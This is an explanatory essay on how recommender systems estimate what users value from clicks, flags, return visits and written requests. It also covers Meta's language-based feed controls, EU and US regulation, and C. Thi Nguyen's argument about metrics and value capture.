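By the data-processing inequality, no model can get more information about value out of a log than the log contains. But an imperfect estimate of value can still be useful. Correcting clicks for a result's position on the screen improved search rankings, even though it recovers only a small part of a searcher's state of mind.

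### Anchoring value to one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, fitted a latent-variable model to data from millions of Twitter users. They studied notifications that Twitter's algorithms chose, such as a message that several accounts had liked a tweet. In the model, the user either values a notification or doesn't, and the aim is to estimate

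P(user values it | everything the user did)

The log can't supply this probability, because it doesn't record which notifications people valued. Milli and colleagues therefore chose an "anchor", a behaviour whose relationship to value they were willing to assume. Their anchor was pressing a button labelled "See less often", and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A small invented case shows how this helps. Suppose people flag 2% of the items they don't value, and never flag items they do value. The company finds that they flag 0.8% of the items they click on. If u is the unvalued share of clicked items, then

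0.02 × u = 0.008, so u = 0.4

People don't value 40% of the items they click on, and a click means a 60% chance of value.

The company can't observe the 2% directly. If it sees that people flag 1% of all items and assumes that they value half of all items, it can infer that they flag 2% of the other half. Milli and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that it affects only the scale of the results. If people valued 80% of items, the flag rate for the rest would be 5%, and u would be 16%. Behaviours with high flag rates would still rank below behaviours with low ones.

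The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- whatever else a person has done with an item, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value it;
- pressing the button doesn't lead to any of the other behaviours, which is plausible if it is usually the last thing a person does with an item;
- once someone has pressed the button, their earlier clicks reveal nothing more about whether they value the item, which follows automatically if nobody ever flags a valued item.

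The method also needs a diagram of which behaviours affect which others. For example, a person has to click on or open a notification before replying to the tweet. Milli and colleagues prove that, given the diagram, the three assumptions and a few starting figures, only one set of probabilities fits the data.

### When some people flag more readily

The invented calculation assumed that people flag 2% of the items they don't value, whatever kind of behaviour is being measured. Suppose that people who reply are more inclined to press buttons, and flag 10% of the items they don't value. If they value 90% of the items they reply to, they flag 10% of the other 10%, or 1% of the items they reply to. The calculation divides 1% by 2% and gives an unvalued share of 50%, so a reply looks like no evidence of value. If they flagged 30% of unvalued items, the calculation would give an unvalued share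 of 150% and a probability of value of −50%.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with clicks. People often need to look at a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. The simplest model did not account for this and gave −1.19 as the probability of value after a click. By the arithmetic above, people must have flagged clicked notifications about 4.4 times as often as notifications in general.

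The table shows the probability of value after each behaviour in three versions of the model, with any impossible probability replaced by the nearest possible one.

| Behaviour | Behaviours unrelated except through value | Adds steps that Twitter requires | Also lets clicks and opens affect flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click in the notifications tab | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
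| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite (now "like") | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

For clicks to affect flagging, the final model must include the rate at which people click on notifications they don't value, which can't be worked out from the button data. Milli and colleagues estimated this rate by comparing random notifications with ones the algorithm had chosen, assuming that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

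Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones, and that they value half of the chosen ones. If they value none of the random ones, they click on 7% of the notifications they don't value. The unvalued half of the chosen notifications then accounts for 3.5 of the 10 percentage points, so 65% of clicks on chosen notifications are on ones people value. If people value 20% of the random ones and the other numbers stay the same, that share is 75%.

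The final model's estimate for a click therefore comes from this comparison and a guess about random notifications, not from the button. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks may raise the click rate for reasons other than value. In that case, the starting figures again rely on the revealed-preference assumption.

The model captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. If someone opens a notification from their home screen and then spends a long time in the app, the probability of value is 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked the notification, the probability after the same long stay is only 0.64, because they might have stayed anyway.

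The 0.93 for a reply is harder to believe because people often reply to posts that annoy them. If they do so without pressing "See less often", the model counts those replies as signs of value.

Milli and colleagues chose not to evaluate the model by engagement, since a measure of value ought to differ from engagement. They turned to a standard handbook on psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence. For a recommender system, these amount to five questions:

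- Are the recorded behaviours rich enough to reflect value?
- Do people act for the reasons the model assumes?
- Do the behaviours relate to value and to each other as expected?
- Does the measure agree with other measures, such as surveys?
- What happens when a platform uses it?

They tested only whether the model related behaviour to value as they expected. They expected every behaviour except turning off notifications to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and a favourite to raise it more than a click. The final model passed, but this is weak evidence that it measures value, because they had added the links from clicks and opens after an earlier version failed. They didn't compare the estimates with survey answers.

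### A latent model on YouTube Shorts

Google has since put a latent-variable model into YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, start from the problem that thirty seconds of watching is all of one video and a sixth of another. One part of their model predicts each signal from the video's length, the session and the user's habits, such as how readily this person presses "like". Another part explains what is left over, using three latent quantities:

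- consumption, which explains watching;
- active response, or how likely the viewer is to react at all;
- valence, or whether the reaction is good or bad.

Without constraints, such a model could mix these quantities together or swap good and bad. The designers prevent this by connecting each signal only to the relevant quantities, and by using survey answers and dislikes to set which direction counts as good. The final score leaves out active response because a strong reaction may be negative.

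In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, and the measures YouTube monitors for side effects didn't change. Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment, so it is hard to judge how far this supports the claim that the model tracks value. They also trained the model from scratch three times, and each time the valence of liked and disliked videos differed by 1.7 to 2 standard deviations. The similar results show that the model is stable, but some difference was to be expected because the model had learned valence partly from likes and dislikes.

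Subtracting the effect of length is valid only if length has nothing to do with value. If people find three-minute videos more worthwhile than ten-second ones, the correction removes some of the value it is meant to measure.

### The timing of return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back instead of what they do during a visit. They start from the two-selves model, in which a platform can't separate wanted viewing from impulsive viewing within a session. They propose that a visit with a strong momentary pull makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a useful visit does so for longer.

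They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + the sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the person's ordinary rate of visiting, and s is the time since the earlier visit. On average, the earlier visit leads to a₁ extra visits through its pull and a₂ through its utility. β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger.

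This invented comparison takes β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 from the researchers' simulations and measures time in days. A gripping visit has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful visit has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. The table shows how much each adds to the daily visit rate.

| Time since the visit | After a gripping visit | After a useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
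| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both visits lead to half an extra visit on average, so the model distinguishes them by when the user returns rather than how often. By comparing return times after sessions with different content, it estimates what gives this user utility and what merely pulls them in. The system then recommends items based only on their estimated utility.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates, the user sees sufficiently varied content, and the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A real recommender system would have trouble meeting the last condition, because it updates its suggestions after every visit.

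The method was tested only on data simulated from its own model. It recovered the user's preferences and achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by pull and utility together achieved about half that utility when the two conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded equally fast, the method couldn't separate them. These tests show the estimation works if the theory is right, but they can't show that real people behave as the theory assumes.

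The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling similar users, but the model would then lose much of what distinguishes one user from another.

The main assumption is that lasting effects come from utility. Zou and colleagues point out that people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A compulsion that lasts for months would count as utility in this model, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Quick returns are ambiguous too. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on evaluating chatbots, notes that users who return within six hours may do so because the assistant helped or because it didn't. A user who gets the help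 they need to fix a dripping tap may not return for a year.

Some companies already use long-term returns in a simpler way. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio service that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a user will come back to a particular podcast, album or playlist. This is a better target than a click, but it doesn't separate utility from habit.

### Showing two items at once

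A choice also doesn't show how much someone values what they chose. One person may mildly like a hit song and another may love Bulgarian folk music, but each person's choice is recorded as one play. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows users two items at a time and lets them pick one or neither. In their main example, popular items have a typical value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a typical value of −1 for most people and a very high value for a few fans, with an average of zero.

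If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items. Users then pick something 84% of the time. When one of the two is a niche item, people who aren't fans pick something only 76% of the time.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular item and one niche item. If the user picks the niche item, the platform keeps offering both kinds. It switches to only popular items once the user's choices suggest they are less likely to be a fan of the niche than was assumed at the start. When fans are very rare and very keen, everyone else sees the mixed pair for only about 1.1 rounds on average. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items.

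| Weight of the next round relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The policy loses less value when the platform gives more weight to the future, because most users are worse off only at the start, while fans benefit for as long as they stay. Exploration also does less harm here than when a system shows one item at a time, since the popular item is still available.

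The large gains depend on how much fans value niche items. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, which is how such a small group can raise average utility by half. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a smoother spread of tastes, using a simpler policy. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then only the kind of item the user picked more often. When few people valued the niche items and the platform gave the future a lot of weight, this policy also raised utility with little loss of engagement.

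The policy doesn't measure value, but it assumes that people always pick whatever is best for them at that moment. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop that assumption. They give each item an "enrichment", which is what the user really wants from it, and a "temptation", and they assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it:

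choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation, where f is greater than c

Suppose c is 0.4 and f is 0.8. A documentary with a choice score of 4.4 and a rating score of 6.8 must then have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2. If f is instead 0.6, the same scores give an enrichment of 11.6 and a temptation of −0.4. The result therefore depends heavily on f, which is how reflective people are when they rate.

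Even a platform that knew both numbers shouldn't simply recommend the most enriching items. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore choose items by the enrichment they expect the user to get, given what else the user could be doing. On simulated data and MovieLens ratings, this did better than methods that ignored temptation.

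### What behaviour alone can't settle

Each of these methods adds an assumption about how people act on their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They divide a person into preferences and a "planner", which is everything that turns preferences into actions, including mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any preferences could produce any actions given a suitable planner.

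Take someone who watches videos until two every morning.

| What the person wants | How they turn it into action |
|---|---|
| To watch until two | They do what they want |
| To stop at eleven | They give in to impulse |
| Never to watch videos | They always do the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed routine |

All four explanations fit equally well. More nights of data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

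Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring the simplest theory doesn't help to work out what people want from what they do. Adding two minus signs to a program for someone who pursues what they want turns it into a program for someone who wants the opposite and always acts against it. The theory that people want to do exactly what they do is simpler still, since it doesn't have to explain their mistakes. A sensible theory has to include how strong each bias is, and why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes sensible theories longer, but they don't prove it.

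In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a pair of tens in his hand would beat her. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. She calls in both cases, even though her preferences are opposite.

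Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, also suggests observing people in changed environments. But such experiments are informative only if we assume that Alice is trying to get what she wants.

Knowing the type of mistake people make may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people whose preferences between sooner and later rewards change as time passes, as in present bias. Even with a correct model of this shift, their behaviour doesn't provide enough information to work out which course of action would be best for them.

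In practice, a company can safely rule out the explanation that people always do the opposite of what they want. People infer each other's preferences from behaviour every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about how the two are related. The theorem matters more for choosing between the first two rows of the table, where both explanations are reasonable and imply different feeds. The assumptions don't have to be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors about preferences, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

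### Checking the assumptions

Although behaviour alone can't establish these assumptions, companies could test most of them against other evidence.

| Method | What it assumes | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Nobody flags what they value, and the diagram includes everything else that affects flagging | Ask a random sample whether they valued a notification, and compare flag rates among people who click, reply or do neither |
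| Chang and colleagues | Video length, session and habits say nothing about value | Ask viewers to judge short and long videos, and see whether the correction removes real differences |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Lasting effects on visits come from utility | Ask regular visitors whether they are glad they came, and see which visits they block when they can set limits |
| Besbes and colleagues | People pick what is best for them | Show mixed pairs at random, and ask people later how much they valued what they chose |
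| Anwar and colleagues | Ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do | Compare quick ratings with ratings a week later |

Nearly all of these checks involve asking people, which assumes that their answers are a better guide to value than their behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of clicked notifications people say they value. At the response rate of Kuaishou's satisfaction survey, collecting that many answers would take a little over ten million views.

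## Can people tell the system in words what they want?

A survey collects answers only to the questions a company has thought to ask. Someone who enjoys videos about plane crashes but is about to fly could instead write "no plane crashes until I land on Thursday", which contains an exclusion, a hint of the reason and an end date. A model of their clicks would predict that they still want these videos, because they have clicked on them so far. A written request is new data, so it isn't bound by the data-processing inequality, which limits only what further calculation on the old data can add.

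Until recently, large recommender systems could make little use of a request written in words. They represent each post as a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map where similar posts are close together, but people can't interpret those numbers. In a June 2026 statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that language models can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion". People can then read what the system has inferred about them and correct it.

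People may want to do more than name a topic. *SteerEval* (2026), a paper on testing recommenders that people can instruct in words, also lists instructions for a particular context, requests for more variety, and long-term or aspirational goals. Words could help most with goals, because people who are failing to act on a goal leave little trace of it in their behaviour.

### What people can use

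Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics the system predicts interest them most, and lets them add or remove topics. By June 2026 it covered Reels, the Explore page and the main feed. But people couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Mosseri said Instagram was working on allowing requests about people, moods and types of content. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 24 October, describes the system behind the feature as running in four places across Instagram and Facebook.

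Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced Dear Algo in February 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), users write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo", followed by what they want to see more or less of. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. In June, Threads added Your Algo, which WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* describes as a personal setting that builds on Dear Algo. A private setting matters for requests like "more about my city", because posting them publicly can show strangers where someone lives.

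Bluesky, a network that already let people choose among feeds made by other users, has announced Attie, an app that builds a new feed from typed commands. People sign in with their existing account, so Attie can draw on what they have been talking about, according to Sarah Perez's TechCrunch article *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. Attie users start a separate feed, whereas Meta's tools adjust one the company designed.

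### One request, step by step

Suppose a Threads user writes "less stressful news, but keep me informed about my city". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, a paper by Meta's engineers, disclose the main steps:

1. A language model breaks the request into features. Each has a type, such as topic, location or freshness, and a sign for more or less.
2. The software matches each feature to a tag in a fixed vocabulary.
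3. It combines the tags into a query using AND, OR and NOT.
4. The query retrieves posts, and a language model sometimes reorders a small number of them.
5. The retrieved posts go into the existing ranking system.

In the paper's example, a request for more women's basketball analysis but fewer score spoilers becomes two tags that a post must have and one that it must not have.

Meta hasn't published the vocabulary, so we can only infer what would happen to the request about the city. There may be a tag for stressful news, or the nearest tags may be "crime" and "war". Stress also depends on the reader. A report of job cuts at a car factory is upsetting mainly to people who know someone working there.

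Even with perfect tags, the software would have to choose a query. The table shows which posts three plausible queries would retrieve.

| Post | News AND city AND NOT stressful | News AND NOT stressful | News AND (city OR NOT stressful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning for the city | No | No | Yes |
| New library in the city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War abroad | No | No | No |
| Discovery of a new frog | No | Yes | Yes |

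The last query is probably what the user meant. The word "but" makes local news an exception to the rule about stress, and a system that misses this would hide the flood warning. All three queries also exclude all stressful news from elsewhere, though the user asked only for less. None of them can include the user's reason, which may affect what they want to see. A user who wants less stressful news because war reports keep them awake may be glad to read the same reports at lunch.

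The request also expires. Meta announced that it would last three days. According to the August paper, Dear Algo requests last seven days, although the posts that a language model has reordered stop after three. A few days is about right for a basketball final, but people usually want to know about their city for as long as they live there. They would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year if it lasted three days, or 52 times if it lasted seven.

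### Back into the ranking formula

At Dear Algo's launch, PPC Land noted that Meta hadn't explained how it weighs requests against other signals. The August paper doesn't give the weights either. A paper on another Meta system does include a formula. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, combine two scores for each post:

final score = α × match with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

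The match is positive for posts the user has asked for and negative for posts they want to avoid. The system removes posts whose match is below a set threshold. Xu and colleagues don't disclose the threshold or α.

The same sentence from a user can have different effects depending on the α and removal threshold the company chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flood warning has a match of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.2, while an alarming story from abroad has a match of −0.3 and a predicted engagement of 0.9. If α is 0.3, the alarming story scores 0.54 and ranks above the flood warning, which scores 0.41. If α is 0.5, the flood warning ranks first, with 0.55 to the story's 0.30. The two tie at an α of about 0.37. A removal threshold of −0.2 would remove the alarming story at any α, but a threshold of −0.5 would let it through.

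Blending has a reasonable purpose, since a post can match a request perfectly and still be dull. Predicted engagement helps to separate good posts about the city from bad ones. Blending is riskiest when someone makes a request because they dislike what they engage with.

On Instagram, a user's edits last until the user changes them, and the system's later guesses can't overwrite them. But behaviour still matters, because the boost for a newly added topic is temporary, and the videos it brings in feed the ordinary learning process along with the user's reactions. After an initial period, the system keeps fetching new videos for a topic only if recent views are above a threshold. A request for documentaries may therefore gradually lose its effect if the person keeps putting them off, as the DVD renters did. This is an inference from the design, since Guo and colleagues don't report what happens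 to requests that people make and then ignore.

### Is the description accurate?

A readable profile lets users check the system's guesses. Guo and colleagues asked 393 users about 7,261 displayed interests, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the rejected interests, 41% were rejected because the user had viewed such content without being interested in it, and 29% because the interest had passed. A click log records neither reason, but the user could now supply them by deleting a line from the profile.

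An accurate list can still be incomplete. A separate test measured the language model's output before the steps that choose what to display. The first ten interests it listed covered only about 29% of those that people had confirmed or added. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because ten entries can't cover all the interests of someone who has forty. But people may not notice when a plausible list leaves out some of their interests.

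People also have trouble anticipating the gaps in their own descriptions. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an interview that takes people through unclear cases before building them a Bluesky feed. Participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to ones built from descriptions they had written unaided. In the city example, the single question "What if the local news is stressful?" would rule out two of the three queries.

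*PILOT* (2025) takes a different approach. A language model turns a user's request into sources, filters and weights, which the user can inspect, pause or undo. The model never scores posts itself. It could still misread "but", though a user who saw the filter could correct it. However, anything the filters can't express, such as a tone, has to be left out.

### Do feeds follow the request?

Some of the best evidence that words add information comes from Xu and colleagues. They found that Meta's ordinary model, which predicts clicks on "Show less", couldn't distinguish posts that matched a user's stated preferences from posts that didn't. The 90th percentile of the predicted probability was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others. Their language model, which takes the stated preferences as input, did much better. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, it found about three-quarters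 of the matches, and about three-quarters of the posts it marked as matches were labelled correctly.

They then ran a live test for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals of posts by 1.70%. But participants could only tap reasons that a language model had written for each post, so the test doesn't show what effect free text would have. A version that offered the new buttons without changing the ranking didn't significantly improve the feed, although people clicked the buttons more.

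When Instagram users added topics themselves, they received at least one matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6% of their new topics. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. When Guo and colleagues switched off every part of the system that acts on added topics, the share with a match fell by 33.5 percentage points, which still left a substantial share. One matching video a day is a weak test, but matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest.

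Removing a topic is harder. Posts on suppressed topics still came back. An extra step that ranked similar posts lower cut the share of topics that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after four weeks. Guo and colleagues report only these relative changes, so it isn't clear how often a removed topic returns.

People reacted to the videos they had asked for in ways that pull apart the usual signals.

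| Signal | Videos matching a declared interest, compared with the same users' other recommendations |
|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55%, against 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44, against 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more often |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less |

A ranking formula that rewarded likes would favour the requested videos, while one that rewarded viewing time would push them down. The comparison isn't randomised, and videos on requested topics may simply be shorter. Still, a company that judges written requests by time spent could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that people don't want what they ask for.

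Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether the posts Dear Algo found were relevant. They used a language model to judge whether posts fitted requests, then had people check a sample of 296 pairs of posts and requests, which deliberately included many borderline cases. People considered 176 of the pairs relevant. The model had passed only 84 of these, along with 5 that people did not consider relevant. When the full system filled 20 slots for a request, an average of 7.7 posts met the model's standard, compared with 5.6 when the system searched with the user's raw words.

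Before the final labels were settled, two human reviewers gave the same label to a pair only 68% of the time. So part of the difficulty is that a short request doesn't determine which posts would satisfy it.

In the week after making a request, people used Threads 4% to 9% more than in the week before. The comparison had no control group, and people may write to Dear Algo because they are already becoming more interested in something, such as a coming match. Wang and colleagues say a randomised test of whether requests improve what people get is still to come.

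*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested a recommender that takes users' requests in words. It used a language model to simulate whether someone who had made a given request would approve of an item, trained a faster model to imitate those judgements, and added the faster model's predictions to the usual weighted sum. In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging and reviewing films, people felt more in control and more satisfied. The study found no loss of engagement, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

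### Most people leave the controls alone

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few users volunteer this kind of feedback, and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls existing controls "limited and underutilized", though it reports signs that some users want more. It recommends offering choices at relevant moments, such as when someone signs up, instead of burying them in settings.

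People are sometimes willing to adjust a feed when the controls are in front of them. Participants in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a study of a user-controlled recommender system, changed settings 248 times and chose "don't recommend" at least 79 times. But people in a study of controls have more reason than usual to try them.

People may also make little use of controls because the controls have often done little. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation investigated YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations and called them ineffective. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report in which a person with health anxiety asked Facebook for "less of this" more than 100 times and still got distressing medical posts. One case can't show how common this is, but anyone who had that experience would have good reason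 to stop using the button.

Written requests are easier to make than changes in a settings menu, so people may use them more. They are still stated preferences and have the same faults as survey answers. However, a person who makes a request sees the result in their own feed and can withdraw the request.

### Choosing between whole algorithms

Instead of giving instructions, people could pick an algorithm designed by someone else, as on Bluesky. This takes less effort, but they have to recognise which algorithm serves them better. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people can do this, using lotteries because a researcher can calculate how good a lottery is for a particular person.

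Schleef first measured how much risk each participant liked. The 284 people in the final analysis then chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm put the best lotteries for that person at the top in ten rounds. In another ten, a platform algorithm also ranked lotteries higher if they cost less to pay out. Participants knew which rounds used "Algorithm 1" and which used "Algorithm 2", but not how the algorithms worked.

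Participants took the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the better algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm, which cost them about $0.70 per round in expected winnings. Each participant then received $1 and could spend some of it to raise their chance of getting the algorithm of their choice for the last ten rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents.

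On average, people paid 14 cents towards the better algorithm. That bought seven percentage points, worth about five cents in expected winnings. Schleef had set the price so high that paying nothing was the most profitable choice for everyone, so the small payments don't show that people undervalued the algorithm. More importantly, what people paid had almost no relation to how much they personally gained. They had a vague sense that one list was better but couldn't put a sensible price on it.

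Social feeds could be easier or harder to judge than lotteries. People know whether a post bored them, whereas few can compare three-outcome lotteries at a glance. But a feed's effects may take months to appear, and no one can calculate the right answer afterwards. Participants could rely only on their own experience, so Schleef suggests testing whether information about the algorithms would help people choose.

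### What the law asks

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of very large platforms a choice between algorithms. Article 38 requires at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, which a platform can provide without following any written requests from users. Article 25 deals with manipulative design, and Article 27 deals with explaining how ranking works and how users can change it. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its non-profiling feeds easy to reach and to stop switching people back to the profiled ones.

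Two American texts go further. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Minnesota has passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which would require accessible controls for stating preferences and limit optimisation that ignores them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make their output consistent with the preferences users express. The bill is a template and binds no company unless a legislature adopts it.

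A court applying such a rule would need a test of consistency. Instagram could show that most new topics get a matching video the same day, and a user could show that a suppressed topic came back. For a request like the one about stressful news, the court would also have to decide whether showing the flood warning respected or ignored the user's wishes.

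## Are there judgements that no signal can carry?

A signal can carry any judgement that a person can put into words, in the sense that a company could record those words. If clicks, surveys and short requests gave a company too little information, it could invite people to write an essay about every video they watch, and it could easily store the essays. But a recommender system still has to turn what it stores into scores, and several arguments from philosophy and sociology conclude that this step will always lose part of the judgement.

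### Why numbers travel well

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, argues that the qualities that make a metric useful to a large institution also make it a poor expression of anyone's values. He builds on the work of the historian Theodore Porter. For example, a teacher's written comments on an essay are detailed, but they make sense only to people who know the subject and the student. A grade makes sense to any admissions officer because the teacher has left out everything that depends on that knowledge.

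Porter gives the example of the hide, an old English measure of land defined as the amount that would support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could tell how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing anything about farming. If, to invent some numbers, a hide is 40 acres in the valley and 120 on the hills, a king who gives every soldier 40 acres gives those in the valley enough to support a family and those on the hills only a third of what they need.

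A like can mean different things, just as a click can. It may express amusement, sympathy or, among a group of old colleagues, "I've seen this", and the people involved know which. A ranking formula that gives all these likes the same weight can add up billions of them only because it ignores what each one meant.

It is less clear how much of the difference a system has to ignore. Nguyen argues that the loss is inevitable given human limits and "the methodologies we are presently using". A king's officials couldn't inspect every field, but a language model can read every comment thread and could often tell sympathy from amusement. Unlike a newspaper that ranks universities, a platform also doesn't have to produce one ranking for everybody, so it could interpret a like differently in different groups.

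Porter's argument rules out only a unit that means the same everywhere and also changes its meaning with the context. Any other loss depends on cost, on methods and on how much of the context anyone has written down. What the old colleagues learned about each other over twenty years in the same office may not be in any text.

Letting users design the metric themselves wouldn't remove the problem. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how the humanities departments at his university agreed to ask the administration for 5% more academic posts and a more racially diverse faculty. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but nobody could think how a changing group of representatives would track creativity over the years. Users who voted on a ranking formula would probably agree on "fewer insults" more easily than on "our kind of humour".

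Nguyen proposes setting different values at different social scales, which he calls "value federalism". Vaccination campaigns need a target that everyone understands, while musical taste doesn't. A social network could have one rule against spam and let each community decide what counts as a good joke.

### When people adopt the metric as their goal

Nguyen's main concern is how metrics affect the people who live with them. In what he calls value capture, a person or group takes over a value from outside, such as a score, and lets it direct their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

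This differs from gaming a system. When American law schools changed their policies to rise in a national ranking, many administrators were responding to pressure, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Many students, however, came to care about the rank itself. The publishers who complained about Facebook's ranking still disliked the posts it rewarded, whereas a captured publisher would no longer have disliked them.

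Value capture can therefore undermine one of the usual checks on a signal, which is to compare it with what people say. Suppose a photographer posts pictures online, and at first her own opinion of a picture has a correlation of 0.2 with its number of likes. Three years later she judges her pictures mainly by their likes, and the correlation is 0.8. A company that compared likes with her survey answers would conclude that likes had become an excellent measure of what she values, when the correlation had risen because her values had changed to match the likes. She might still say that she cares about interesting pictures, but use likes to decide which ones are interesting.

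Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics, and he doesn't claim that value capture is always bad. Someone can set a step target, ask after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. Many people choose such targets to help with a weak will. In an interview for Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen praised a listener who set out to hike 300 miles in a year with his dog and logged every walk in a spreadsheet. The listener became obsessed with the spreadsheet and gained a hiking companion.

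*The Score*, Nguyen's 2026 book, asks why scores are so liberating in games and so deadening in institutions. In the interview, he said this is partly because players can pick another game, and the points stop mattering when the game ends. People can rarely opt out of an official metric.

The evidence for value capture is thinner for feeds than for school rankings. It is a risk mainly for people who post, because they can see their like counts. People who only watch never see the scores that a system gives to videos, so they have no number to adopt. Value capture also happens only to some people under some conditions, so it can't show that a signal must fail.

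### The funny video and the difficult report

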